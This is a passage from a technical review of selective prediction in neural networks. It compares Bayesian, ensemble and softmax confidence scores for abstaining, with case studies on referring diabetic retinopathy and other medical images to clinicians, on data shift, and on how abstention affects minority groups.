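where u is a measure of the similarity of two texts. The system returns the candidate with the highest score, and it can abstain if even that score is low. Suppose that three sampled networks translate a sentence in nearly the same words and a fourth writes something unrelated. One of the three similar translations then wins, with a lower score than if all four had agreed. Daheim and colleagues found this score useful for deciding when to abstain. The method also improved the chosen texts, and did so more when the sampled networks produced more varied outputs. It needs no access to the models' probabilities, so it also works with commercial models that return only text.

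### Forecasting air pollution

Toure and Stephens found a case in which the better method depends on the coverage. They used a small recurrent network to forecast the concentration of fine particles in Beijing's air from the previous 24 hours of measurements. The task is to predict a number, so they measured the mean absolute error of the forecasts left after dropping those with the highest predictive variance. The Bayesian networks used 150 weight samples, and the ensemble had five members. The table gives the errors in micrograms per cubic metre.

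| Network | Coverage 100% | Coverage 90% | Coverage 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 10.45 | 9.45 | 9.21 |
| Mean-field Bayesian | 10.55 | 9.46 | 8.82 |
| Low-rank Bayesian | 10.63 | 9.43 | 8.71 |

The ensemble was best at full coverage, when it had to make every forecast. Toure and Stephens place the crossover at about 85% to 90% coverage and recommend the low-rank network below that. At 90% the three methods are practically tied, since the low-rank network leads by only 0.02 and its error at full coverage had a standard deviation of 0.20 between training runs. At 80% it leads by 0.5, and its error is 18% lower than at full coverage, compared with 12% lower for the ensemble.

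This gain comes from better ranking of the forecasts, since the low-rank network has the larger error before any are dropped. The number of samples may explain part of the gain. For normally distributed forecasts, a standard deviation estimated from five samples is uncertain by about 35%, and one estimated from 150 by about 6%. The ensemble used the same noise estimate for every hour, so it ranked forecasts only by how much its five members disagreed. A larger ensemble might have ranked them better.

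The advantage did not extend to the experiment on classifying film reviews. At full coverage, the ensemble was 82.5% accurate and the low-rank network 80.6%. The ensemble also had higher selective accuracy, 0.933 against 0.917, averaged as the share of right answers given rises from zero to one.

The film-review experiment lacks the most relevant baseline, a single ordinary network with a threshold on its softmax output. Toure and Stephens ranked the reviews by disagreement, which is always zero for a single network. The single network's figure of 0.812 equals its accuracy, as expected if the ranking carried no information. Ranking by softmax output would probably have given a better result.

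### How hard the softmax score is to beat

Many new confidence scores perform well in the papers that introduce them but do not beat the ordinary softmax output in wider tests. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) reached this conclusion after comparing methods from four research fields. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) likewise found no advanced score that consistently beat the softmax output.

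Jaeger and colleagues' result is weaker evidence against Bayesian methods than it sounds, because their winning "softmax baselines" include the softmax output averaged over 50 dropout samples. The table gives the AURC in per cent (lower is better) for small convolutional networks on test data similar to the training data. iWildCam contains wildlife camera photographs, CAMELYON images of tissue, and SVHN images of house numbers.

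| Test set | Softmax | Softmax averaged over dropout | Dropout mutual information | Deep Gamblers, own score | Deep Gamblers, softmax averaged over dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 6.23 | 5.26 | 5.35 | 10.1 | 5.48 |
| BREEDS | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 1.10 | 0.71 |
| CAMELYON | 1.01 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| CIFAR-100 | 7.02 | 6.70 | 7.69 | 8.98 | 6.63 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
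| SVHN | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.46 |

Averaging over dropout samples did better than the plain softmax output on all six test sets, with a relative reduction in AURC of 2% to 31%. With a pretrained vision transformer in place of the small networks, averaging did better on five of the six but clearly worse on iWildCam, where the AURC rose from 8.6% to 11.3%. Mutual information did worse than the averaged softmax on every test set in the table.

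Some of dropout's advantage comes from a more accurate classifier. Jaeger and colleagues found that dropout improved the trained classifier on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. ConfidNet, which trains an extra network to predict the probability of the true class, separated right answers from wrong ones better on both datasets. But its classifier made more errors, and its AURC was worse than averaged dropout's. Traub and colleagues found on BREEDS that the small gains also depend on the measure.

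A rounding error can make the ordinary network look much worse than it is. When one logit is far above the others, a computer rounds the softmax output to exactly 1, and all inputs with that output tie for the highest confidence. For the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, the AURC was 0.095% with 64-bit numbers, 0.35% with the usual 32 bits and 0.76% with 16 bits, although the accuracy was the same. Averaging over dropout samples improved the 64-bit figure only to 0.086%. An experiment that used 32-bit numbers only for the ordinary network could therefore show a large Bayesian gain that was almost entirely due to rounding. Jaeger and colleagues recommend 64-bit logits, or temperature scaling before the softmax.

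### Networks trained to abstain

Another alternative to a posterior is to make abstention part of the training. SelectiveNet, which Geifman and El-Yaniv introduced in 2019, has a second output g(x) between 0 and 1 that says how willing the network is to answer. Training minimises

Σ g(xᵢ) × lossᵢ / Σ g(xᵢ) + λ × max(0, c − average of g)²

The first term is the average loss on the inputs the network answers. The second penalises the network if its coverage falls below a target c, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the network could lower its loss by answering only a few easy inputs.

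Deep Gamblers adds an abstention output to the ordinary classes. If p_y is the probability of the true class and p_a is the abstention output, the loss for one example is

−log(p_y + p_a/o)

where o is a constant greater than 1. With o = 4, a network that gives the true class 0.1 and abstention 0.8 has the same loss as one that gives the true class 0.3 and does not abstain. Abstaining therefore softens the loss on difficult examples, but on easy ones the network does better to put the probability on the right class.

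*Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) compares SelectiveNet, Deep Gamblers and a new method on four datasets, selecting predictions first by each method's own confidence score and then by the softmax output of the same network. Selection by softmax generally gave lower error. The new method, which uses the softmax output to guide the selection score during training, improved on SelectiveNet most at low coverage.

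Jaeger and colleagues found similar results. The Deep Gamblers network did better with the averaged softmax than with its own abstention score on five of the six test sets. With the averaged softmax, it also beat the ordinary dropout network on four of them. Training to abstain can evidently improve a classifier even if the user ignores the abstention output.

The two approaches can also be combined, since a user can average the outputs of a network trained to abstain. In Rabanser and Papernot's comparison on CIFAR-100, self-adaptive training ranked between plain softmax and an ensemble of five, but the ensemble required training and running five networks instead of one.

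### The same computation spent on a larger network

Few of these experiments compare ordinary and Bayesian methods using equal computation. The fairest comparisons are IVON's mean weights against AdamW, with one pass each, and IVON against dropout, with 64 passes each. In the other comparisons, a Bayesian network with 64 samples takes about 64 times as much computation per answer as the ordinary network. A user with that much computing power could also consider a larger network.

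The VQAv2 picture questions allow a rough comparison between a larger ordinary network and a smaller Bayesian one. At the 1% limit, BEiT-3 large trained with AdamW answered 32.2% of the questions in a single pass, while BEiT-3 base trained with IVON answered 24.7% using 64 passes. The larger network was also more accurate at full coverage, 78.6% against 73.8%. It needs more memory and computation to train, but one pass through it takes far less computation than 64 passes through the base version.

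Jaeger and colleagues found a similar effect on CIFAR-100. Replacing the small convolutional network with the pretrained transformer lowered the AURC from 7.0% to 1.4%, whereas averaging over dropout samples had lowered it only to 6.7%. They attribute the improvement to the rise in accuracy from 73% to 92%, since the transformer ranked its answers no better than the small network did. On iWildCam the transformer did worse, with an AURC of 8.6% against 6.2%, perhaps because its pretraining on ImageNet did not suit wildlife photographs.

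Bayesian training remains useful with a larger network. Using IVON's mean weights raised BEiT-3 large's coverage on VQAv2 from 32.2% to 35.4% without any extra computation at prediction time. Sampling added less than two percentage points and took 64 times the computation. The variance-propagation method uses the same posterior in one pass, so it needs less computation than sampling.

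## Referring uncertain cases to clinicians

When a network abstains in a clinic, someone else has to make the diagnosis. In *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017) introduced a simple test of such referrals, which later studies of retinal images copied. They ranked the test images by the network's uncertainty, set aside the least certain ones as if for a clinician, and scored the network on the rest, without involving an actual clinician. This produces an accuracy-coverage curve, usually drawn with the referral rate (one minus coverage) on the horizontal axis.

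### Retinal photographs

Leibig and colleagues trained a network to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Clinicians had graded each photograph from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most advanced stage), and the network was trained to separate grade 0 from the rest. They measured its uncertainty by the standard deviation over Monte Carlo dropout samples. The network was right on about 87% of the 53,576 test images. Referring the most uncertain 20% raised its accuracy on the remaining images to at least 90%, which means its accuracy on the referred images was at most about 75%. Referring a random 20% left accuracy at 87%.

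They also ranked the images by the ordinary network's output, with dropout switched off. For mild disease, this did worse than random referral at referral rates up to about 30%, and they concluded that referral needs a Bayesian method. But they measured performance by the AUC, here the probability that a random diseased image gets a higher disease score than a random healthy one. The AUC on the kept images can fall while accuracy rises. If most of the kept images are ones the network confidently called healthy, the few diseased images among them are ones it missed, so they have low disease scores.

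*A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks* (Filos, Farquhar and colleagues, 2019) compared several methods on the same photographs, with sight-threatening disease (grades 2 to 4) as the target. Its ordinary and dropout networks have the same trained weights and differ only in that the dropout network averages over 100 samples. *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (Band, Rudner and colleagues, 2022) used a network about ten times larger, five samples per network, and 42,670 of the test images. The table gives the accuracy on kept images, in per cent.

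| Network | Filos, all kept | Filos, 50% kept | Band, all kept | Band, 50% kept | Band, 30% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2 | 86.1 | 88.6 | 95.9 | 96.5 |
| Mean-field variational | 84.3 | 88.1 | 85.7 | 94.5 | 95.9 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 84.5 | 91.3 | 90.9 | 97.4 | 98.1 |
| Deep ensemble | 84.6 | 89.9 | 90.3 | 97.2 | 97.9 |
| Ensemble of dropout networks | 85.3 | 92.4 | 91.6 | 97.8 | 98.4 |
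| Random referral | 84.2 | 84.8 | | | |

Sampling made a large difference in the study by Filos and colleagues. The ordinary and dropout networks were equally accurate without referral, but dropout led by 5.2 points at 50% coverage. In the study by Band and colleagues, the ordinary network did much better under referral, and dropout led by only 1.5 points at 50% coverage. Dropout still seems to have ranked the images better, because it made 20% fewer errors than the ordinary network when no images were referred and 37% fewer at 50% coverage. Mean-field variational inference did worse than the ordinary network at all three referral rates.

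Only 19.2% of the test images show sight-threatening disease, so a program that labeled every image "healthy" would be right 80.8% of the time. Without referral, the networks of Filos and colleagues were only about four percentage points more accurate than that. A network can also raise its accuracy on the cases it keeps by keeping mostly healthy eyes. Before relying on a curve of accuracy against referral rate, a hospital would need to know how many diseased eyes the network labels healthy without referring them.

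Jaskari, Sahlsten and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty-aware deep learning methods for robust diabetic retinopathy classification*, added photographs from routine care at a Finnish hospital. Their ordinary network also gave useful uncertainties, which they attribute to strong regularization, which constrains the weights during training. On the benchmark photographs, referring half the images raised the ordinary network's AUC from 95.0% to 97.4% and the dropout network's from 95.7% to 98.4%. When they trained and tested on the hospital's images, both networks started at 96.9%. The ordinary network reached 98.0% and the dropout network 98.6%, a difference within the sampling error. A carefully trained ordinary network can therefore support referral, contrary to the 2017 conclusion.

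The choice of uncertainty score mattered more when the network had to assign one of the five grades. In this task, referral by predictive entropy was no longer reliable on the hospital images. Jaskari and colleagues evaluated the assigned grades with a measure of agreement that penalises each error by the square of its distance from the true grade. Replacing entropy with the expected penalty improved referral on both the hospital and the benchmark images. Chow's rule follows the same principle when errors carry unequal penalties.

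Ramalingam, Riaz and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Safety in Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*, also predicted five grades. They replaced the last layer of a trained network with a variational Bayesian layer and accepted predictions with a probability above 0.7. This threshold kept 74.5% of the images, and 89.9% of the predictions for those images were correct. They do not state the accuracy without abstention, but it was at most about 87%, because the rejected images all had confidences below 0.7 and the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 2.2 points. The ordinary network was more accurate overall than the Bayesian one, and they give no result for the ordinary network at the same threshold, so their figures show a trade-off between accuracy and coverage but no advantage for the Bayesian layer.

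### Small test sets

Studies of other diseases report similar gains, often from far fewer images. *BayesNetCNN* (2022) describes a network that uses brain images to distinguish Alzheimer's patients from healthy people, sampling variants of itself on each pass. *Bayesian deep learning with selective inference for uncertainty-aware breast ultrasound classification*, by Ali, Sallow and Hassan, combines two networks with Monte Carlo dropout. Its figures in the table come from the abstract. The table also includes the mammogram study, *An Efficient Confidence Measure-Based Evaluation Metric for Breast Cancer Screening*, and the cervical-cell study by Albzour and Lam. The last column shows each network's accuracy on the cases it referred, calculated from the other figures.

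| Images | Size of test set | Accuracy on all | Coverage | Accuracy on kept | Accuracy on referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, Alzheimer's disease | "a large cohort" | 86% | 75% | 95% | 59% |
| Mammogram patches | 339 in each of five splits | 81% | 75% | 88% | 60% |
| Breast ultrasound | 117 | 93.2% | 62.4% | 97.3% | 86% |
| Cervical cells, average of two networks | 917 | 97.3% | 72.8% | 100% | 90% |

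The ultrasound network got 109 of 117 images right when it classified every image. When it could abstain, it kept 73 of the 117 and got 71 right, the reported accuracy of 97.26%. With two errors in 73, the 95% interval for the true error rate runs from about 0.3% to 9.5%. The reported accuracy implies about 27 errors per 1,000 kept cases, but the data are compatible with anywhere from about 3 to 95. With 20 errors in 730 kept images, the error rate would be the same, but the interval would narrow to about 1.7% to 4.2%.

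Comparing the uncertainty score with random referral is a more direct test of whether it helped. The network made eight errors on the 117 images, so keeping a random 73 would leave five errors on average, and two or fewer about 3% of the time. The score therefore probably found some of the errors, but the sample is too small to establish how accurate the network is on the cases it keeps. In a study by Leibig and colleagues with over 50,000 images, the 95% intervals for uncertainty-based and random referral stopped overlapping before the network had referred 2% of the cases.

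The mammogram study's accuracy at the strictest setting for which it reports any answers is also uncertain, because the network kept only 28 of 339 images. It was right on 27 of them (96%), and the 95% interval for the error rate runs from about 0.1% to 18%. The study reports a standard deviation of 0.8 points across its five splits, but a single image changes the accuracy by 3.6 points, so that figure greatly understates the uncertainty. Accuracy on randomly chosen sets of 28 images was 80%, so the whole gain is unlikely to be luck.

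For the cervical cells, Albzour and Lam's averaged pair of networks made no errors on its 668 most confident predictions. If they had fixed that coverage beforehand, the 95% interval for the error rate would be 0 to 0.6%. But they found the coverage by looking for the first error, so the true rate is probably higher than that interval suggests. They warn against treating this cutoff as a clinically validated threshold. Their pair averages two different architectures and does not sample from a posterior. Abnormal cells appear in 74% of the test images, whereas most slides in a screening programme are normal.

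Harper and Southern tested their heartbeat network, which answers only when a chosen share of dropout samples agree, on two groups of volunteers who had rated their feelings after watching videos. Among 40 people, accuracy rose from 81% with no abstention to 90% when nine-tenths of the samples had to agree. Among 25 people, it rose from 71% to 86%. The paper plots the loss of coverage but doesn't give numbers for it. The two datasets contain at most 640 and 450 recordings, and because recordings from the same person resemble each other, they carry less information than the same number of independent cases. The network was also more certain about recordings with low ratings, so a stricter threshold changes the mix of emotions among its answers as well as their accuracy.

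### Where the Bayesian network did worse

Referral cannot make up for a posterior that produces poor predictions. In *Comparing a deterministic and a Bayesian classification neural network for chest diseases*, Nolde and Lasowski built an ordinary and a variational version of CheXNet, a deep network for detecting 14 diseases in chest X-rays. They trained on about 98,700 images and tested on 432. The ordinary network reached an AUC of 0.834 and the Bayesian one 0.658, where 0.5 is chance. The Bayesian network had fallen to chance level in its first training run and improved only after they changed the training settings and gave more weight to missed disease.

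On most test images, the sampled probabilities lay between 0.6 and 0.8 for every disease. Nolde and Lasowski suspect that the weight distributions started out too wide and that training could not narrow them. They did not test abstention, but a threshold below 0.6 would accept nearly every answer and one above 0.8 would reject nearly every answer. A threshold between those values would help little, because scores in that range hardly distinguish sick patients from healthy ones.

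The result is consistent with the benchmark by Band and colleagues, in which mean-field inference performed poorly, but other Bayesian methods have improved medical classifiers. In *Risk-Aware Machine Learning Classifier for Skin Lesion Diagnosis*, Monte Carlo dropout improved three standard networks by 1.4% to 2.2%. The deepest network, DenseNet-169, improved by 6.1% on basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, but did not improve significantly on melanoma, which is more dangerous. *Calibrated Bayesian Deep Learning for Explainable Decision Support Systems* (2026) reports better calibration on pneumonia, diabetic retinopathy and skin lesions, but better calibration alone does not improve the choice of cases to refer.

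### The accuracy of network and clinician together

Every patient needs a diagnosis, including those whose cases the network refers. Let c be the coverage, A the selective accuracy and H the clinicians' accuracy on the referred cases. The whole system then has

system accuracy = c × A + (1 − c) × H

If b is the network's own accuracy on the referred cases, the network alone would have c × A + (1 − c) × b. The gain from referral is the difference:

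gain over the network alone = (1 − c) × (H − b)

Referral improves diagnoses only if clinicians do better than the network on the cases it refers, regardless of its accuracy on the cases it keeps. For the brain images and mammogram patches, clinicians would have to be right more than about 60% of the time. For the retinal photographs, they would have to exceed 84%, the accuracy of Band and colleagues' dropout network on the half it referred. For the cervical cells, they would have to exceed 90%.

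A hospital where clinicians already read every case needs a different comparison. If K is their accuracy on the cases that the network would keep, then

gain over clinicians alone = c × (A − K)

Clinicians read the referred cases with or without the network, so those cases do not affect whether the combined system is more accurate than clinicians alone. It is more accurate only if the network outperforms the clinicians on the cases it does not refer.

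In a hypothetical hospital, a network classifies 1,000 scans with 90% accuracy. It keeps 800 of them and gets 760 right (95%). It refers the other 200 to clinicians, and would have got 140 of those right (70%). Clinicians reading all 1,000 scans would be right on 92%. The combined accuracy of the network and clinicians depends on how the clinicians' errors are divided between the kept and the referred scans.

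| Clinicians on referred scans | Clinicians on kept scans | Network alone | Clinicians alone | Network and clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 92% | 90% | 92% | 94.4% |
| 80% | 95% | 90% | 92% | 92.0% |
| 70% | 97.5% | 90% | 92% | 90.0% |

If the referred scans are no harder than the others for clinicians, the network and clinicians together are more accurate than either alone. If clinicians are right on only 80% of the referred scans, the combination is as accurate as clinicians alone, though they read 200 scans instead of 1,000. At 70%, the hospital pays for 200 readings and gets no fewer errors than with the network alone. Sending clinicians 200 random scans would then do slightly better, at 90.4%, because they would see easier cases on which they outperform the network. The network's selective accuracy is 95% in all three rows, so the usual accuracy-coverage curve cannot distinguish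 them.

Clinicians do seem to find referred cases harder. Leibig and colleagues found that the most uncertain images came disproportionately from the grades on either side of the line between "healthy" and "diseased". At one threshold, patients with one eye labelled healthy and the other diseased accounted for nearly 20% of the referred images and about 8% of the kept ones. Ramalingam and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Ayhan and colleagues, who estimated uncertainty by a different method and found that experts often struggled with the same cases as the network.

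None of this determines H, and the retinal benchmarks did not measure it. Their correct labels are grades that clinicians assigned. If two clinicians agreed on only 80% of the borderline photographs, the second would score only 80% against the first's labels, however skilled both were. A proper trial would have clinicians read the kept and the referred cases without knowing which were which, and compare their readings of both groups with a more reliable diagnosis. In *Uncertainty-Aware Classification*, Kampen, Reimann and colleagues (2026) do study a combined human-AI decision on two medical tasks, and examine how its performance depends on which of the network's weights are random.

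### The workload

Band and colleagues suggest using the referral curve to plan clinicians' work, by looking up the referral rate needed for a target accuracy or the accuracy achievable at a given referral rate.

The curve also shows how many images clinicians must read to remove one error. For the dropout network of Band and colleagues, referring the less certain half of the 42,670 images gives clinicians 21,335 images to read and removes about 3,330 of the network's errors, or one for every 6.4 images. Raising the referral rate from 50% to 70% adds 8,534 images but removes only about 310 more errors, or one for every 27 images. These figures assume that clinicians make no mistakes. If they were right on 90% of the first 21,335 images, they would make about 2,130 errors of their own and would have to read about 18 images for each error avoided overall.

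The referral rate understates specialists' work because it leaves out patients the network confidently classifies as diseased. Under international guidelines, patients with moderate or worse retinopathy should see an ophthalmologist, so these patients need an appointment too. With 19% of images diseased and 20% uncertain, up to 39% could require a specialist, depending on how far the two groups overlap.

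The benchmarks also count images, whereas a clinic refers patients, who have one image per eye. A patient needs an appointment if the network is uncertain about either image. If it is uncertain about 20% of images, and the uncertain images always come in pairs, 20% of patients are referred. If uncertainty is instead independent between the two eyes, 36% are referred, and a clinic with appointments for 20% of its patients would have to set the threshold so that the network refers only about 11% of images.

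## When the data change or differ between groups

The guarantees from held-out data apply only while new inputs come from the same population as that data. If the population changes, a fixed threshold will not keep coverage or accuracy at the levels the user set.

Suppose a hospital's network accepts 95% of easy scans and gets 99% of those right, and accepts 30% of hard scans and gets 80% of those right. If 90% of the scans are easy, then

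coverage = 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.885

selective accuracy = (0.9 × 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.30 × 0.80) / 0.885 = 98.4%

The hospital then starts taking difficult cases from elsewhere, and half of its scans are now hard. Coverage falls to 0.625 and selective accuracy to 94.4%, although the network does as well as before on each kind of scan. Out of every 1,000 scans, 375 go to a doctor, up from 115, and the network gives 35 wrong answers, up from 15. The hospital cannot restore both accuracy and coverage by changing the threshold, because raising it to restore accuracy would reduce coverage further.

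If the hospital uses Chow's rule and the probabilities are still accurate for each scan, it should keep the same threshold, because the rule's threshold depends only on the costs. A hospital with a target accuracy or coverage has to set a new threshold.

### When only the mix changes

Importance weighting, one of the remedies that Rabanser and Papernot list for changed data, uses old labelled data to estimate how a threshold will perform on the new mix. It works as long as the network performs as before on each kind of input. Each held-out scan is weighted by its kind's new share of the data divided by its old share, so an easy scan gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and a hard one gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. The weighted data give the new accuracy of 94.4% without any new labels. The estimate is noisier than before because a tenth of the scans now carry half of the weight. A thousand held-out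 scans give about as precise an estimate as 360 scans from the new mix would.

This requires the new proportions. When the classes themselves have become more or less common, unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate them. Shrikumar, Alexandari and Kundaje (2018), in *A Flexible and Adaptive Framework for Abstention under Class Imbalance*, use a method that Saerens and colleagues published in 2002. It multiplies each class probability by the ratio of the new share of that class to the old one, and rescales the results to add up to one:

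new p(y | x) ∝ old p(y | x) × (new share of y) / (old share of y)

If the share of patients with a disease rises from 10% to 30%, a scan's 0.95 probability of "healthy" should be corrected to 0.83. With a threshold of 0.95, the network would have answered before the correction but abstains after it. The correction assumes that the old probabilities were calibrated and that the disease looks the same on a scan as before.

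Shrikumar and colleagues simulated such changes and found that the correction tended to improve several standard abstention rules. It did not help a rule that sets a separate threshold for each class by trial and error on validation data, because those thresholds may not suit the new class proportions.

### Corrupted images and a new hospital

Rabanser and Papernot tested CIFAR-10 classifiers on test images with 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and compression. As the corruption grew stronger, the accuracy-coverage curve fell further below its upper limit. The gap also widened for a cancer detector on tissue slides from a hospital outside the training data. They conclude that abstention no longer isolates the easy inputs. But the gap also grows when a network makes more errors, so its growth alone does not prove that the ranking of inputs by confidence got worse.

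Batch normalisation layers may cause part of the new-hospital problem. They subtract a mean from the activations and divide by a standard deviation. During training they compute both from the current batch of images, but afterwards they normally use stored averages from the training data, which may not suit slides with a different stain. In *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023) instead computed the mean and standard deviation from each batch of new slides. On the same hospital dataset, this removed the whole difference in accuracy between familiar and new hospitals. The drawback for selective prediction is that a slide's confidence then depends on the other slides in its batch, so the network might answer for a slide in one batch and abstain on it in another.

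*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) is the standard early comparison of methods on changed data. It applied 16 kinds of corruption at five strengths to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Accuracy and the quality of the uncertainty estimates fell for every method as the corruption grew. Temperature scaling, fitted on clean held-out images, gave good calibration on clean test images but lost much of it on corrupted ones. On advertising data with scrambled features, it gave worse probabilities than no recalibration. Ensembles did best overall, and five members gave most of the benefit. Doubling the width of a single network did not help under medium or strong corruption, so the ensembles' advantage was not due simply to size.

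Seligmann and colleagues later tested natural changes in the data, such as wildlife photographs from new camera sites and satellite images from later years. For convolutional networks, ensembles were again clearly more accurate and better calibrated than single networks, even when all members started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in their last layers. For transformers fine-tuned on text, ensembles gave no benefit. Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the members all reached the same solution because they started so close together. Mean-field variational inference on the last layer was the most accurate method for text, but no better calibrated than ordinary training. Both text experiments used one small transformer, DistilBERT. The study measured accuracy and calibration, but not accuracy at a given coverage.

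### Why a more exact posterior can do worse

These methods all approximate the posterior, but a closer approximation can perform worse when the data change. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) found this in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which can come much closer to the exact posterior than dropout or variational methods. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the Bayesian average was more accurate than an ordinary network by over five percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, it classified 44% correctly, compared with 69% for the ordinary network.

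These figures are measured without abstention, but they limit what any threshold can achieve. To reach a selective accuracy of 90%, the Bayesian network could answer at most 49% of the pixelated images, even with a perfect ranking. The limit for the ordinary network is 77%.

Izmailov and colleagues explain the failure with handwritten digits, whose corner pixels are black in every training image. A black pixel has the value zero, so the weight attached to it is always multiplied by zero and has no effect on the network's predictions during training. The data therefore contain no information about this weight, so its posterior is the same as its prior. Ordinary training penalises large weights, which pushes this one to zero.

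Suppose the prior on each weight is standard normal, and a corruption raises 100 of these black pixels to 0.5. The input to each unit in a fully connected first layer then shifts by a random amount that has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √100 = 5 and differs between weight samples. In the ordinary network, the weights on these pixels are zero, so the input does not shift.

The same thing happens in any direction in which the training inputs do not vary. If two pixels always have equal values, the training data determine only the sum of their weights, w₁ + w₂, and the difference w₁ − w₂ keeps its prior spread. If a corruption then sets the pixels to 0.8 and 0.2, the layer's input gains a random term, 0.3 × (w₁ − w₂). Convolutional layers have the same problem when the regularity lies within small patches of an image. Noise breaks such regularities, while rotating or shifting an image mostly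 preserves them. The Bayesian networks did suffer more from noise. Dropout, SWAG and ensembles largely avoid the problem because their weights stay close to those of ordinary training.

The remedy that Izmailov and colleagues propose is a different prior for the first layer, with covariance

αΣ + εI

where Σ is the covariance of the training inputs, α sets the scale, I is the identity matrix and ε is a small constant. In a direction where the inputs never vary, the prior variance is only ε, so the weights stay near zero. This prior made the Bayesian networks competitive with ensembles on many changed datasets, with especially large gains on noise. It was not a complete cure. On CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast, the Bayesian average still did worse than an ordinary network. Concentrating the posterior more tightly around its peaks helped with some kinds of noise but hurt on other corruptions.

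*Robustness to corruption in pre-trained Bayesian neural networks* (2022) introduces ShiftMatch, which adjusts the network's activations at test time so that their correlations match those in the training data, without changing the posterior. At the strongest corruption, ShiftMatch raised accuracy by 24.6 points for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and 13.1 points for an ordinary network. Batch normalisation with statistics from the test images, used by itself, raised accuracy for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo by 21.9 points. Someone who already has weight samples could therefore try batch normalisation, the simpler correction, before sampling again with a new prior.

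### Inputs from no known class

Changing a network's weights cannot add a missing class, such as one for the cat on the dog-breed website. The posterior represents uncertainty about the weights, not about whether the list of classes is complete. If most weight samples rely on the same features of the ears and coat, they may all predict "beagle", and averaging their predictions leaves the confidence high.

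Ovadia and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on letters. Most methods classified the letters as digits with high confidence. Variational inference gave the most uncertain predictions for the letters, but it was hard to train on larger problems. Ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 were highly accurate on images of the same kind and gave highly uncertain predictions for images of house numbers.

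A threshold can remove some unknown inputs, but the network will misclassify any that pass. Suppose a network accepts 95% of known inputs and 30% of unknown ones, and is 99% accurate on the known inputs it accepts. If 5% of all inputs are unknown, selective accuracy falls from 99% to 97.4%, and the unknown inputs cause 62% of the wrong answers.

McDougall, Rauchas and Rafe (2025), in *Bayesian Deep Neural Networks with Agnostophilic Approaches*, tuned Bayesian networks to widen the difference in confidence between known and unknown classes, then set a threshold between the two levels. They give an average confidence of 0.85 for known images and 0.65 for unknown ones as an example of a useful difference. They report that their approach performs about as well as established methods for separating known from unknown classes.

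Such a threshold also works less well the more the confidences vary within each group. If both groups had normally distributed confidences with a standard deviation of 0.15, a threshold of 0.75 would accept a quarter of the unknown images and reject a quarter of the known ones. The user also needs examples of unknown images to measure the difference between the groups, and the unknown images that arrive later may be of a different kind.

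### When abstention helps some groups more than others

Even if the population stays the same, average accuracy can hide large differences between groups within it. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, studied five datasets in which networks pick up a misleading cue. In one, the network is trained to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so the network can learn to use tubes and other devices as signs of fluid. It then does badly on patients who have the fluid but no device, who may not have been diagnosed yet.

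Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as coverage fell, but the worst group's accuracy fell when the task was to identify hair colour in photographs of celebrities. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, reducing average coverage to 50% raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, while the second-worst group's rose more, from 77% to 95%. Monte Carlo dropout and the ordinary softmax score gave similar results.

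To explain this, Jones and colleagues define the margin of a prediction as its confidence if the prediction is right and minus its confidence if it is wrong. For two classes, the confidence is half the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability the network gives to the class it predicts, so a confidence of 1 corresponds to a probability of 0.88. The network abstains when the margin lies between −τ and τ, where τ is the confidence threshold. They prove that if a group's margins follow a normal distribution, or another symmetric distribution from a certain broad family, raising the threshold increases the group's accuracy if it starts above 50% and decreases it if it starts below.

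In this invented example, a minority makes up 10% of the inputs, and margins in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The mean margin is 1.5 for the majority. For the minority, it is −0.25 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

| Group | Accuracy with no abstention | Accuracy at τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 93.3% | 99.1% |
| Minority, first case | 40.1% | 31.8% |
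| Everyone, first case | 88.0% | 95.7% |
| Minority, second case | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Everyone, second case | 90.9% | 98.2% |

In the first case, a stricter threshold raises the network's average accuracy but lowers its accuracy for the minority. In the second, accuracy rises for both groups, and the gap between them shrinks from 24 points to 17. Jones and colleagues use a more demanding comparison, in which they withhold the same total numbers of right and wrong answers but choose them at random, without regard to group. That would raise the minority's accuracy to 92.3%, so the actual threshold removes too few of the minority's errors.

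Near full coverage, when both groups start above 50% accuracy, the minority can match this random standard only if

f_majority(0) / f_minority(0) ≤ (majority error rate) / (minority error rate)

where f(0) is the density of margins at zero, which determines how quickly a group loses answers as the threshold starts to rise. In the second case, the minority has 4.6 times the majority's error rate but loses answers only 2.7 times as fast, so the condition fails. The larger the initial difference in accuracy, the harder the condition is to meet.

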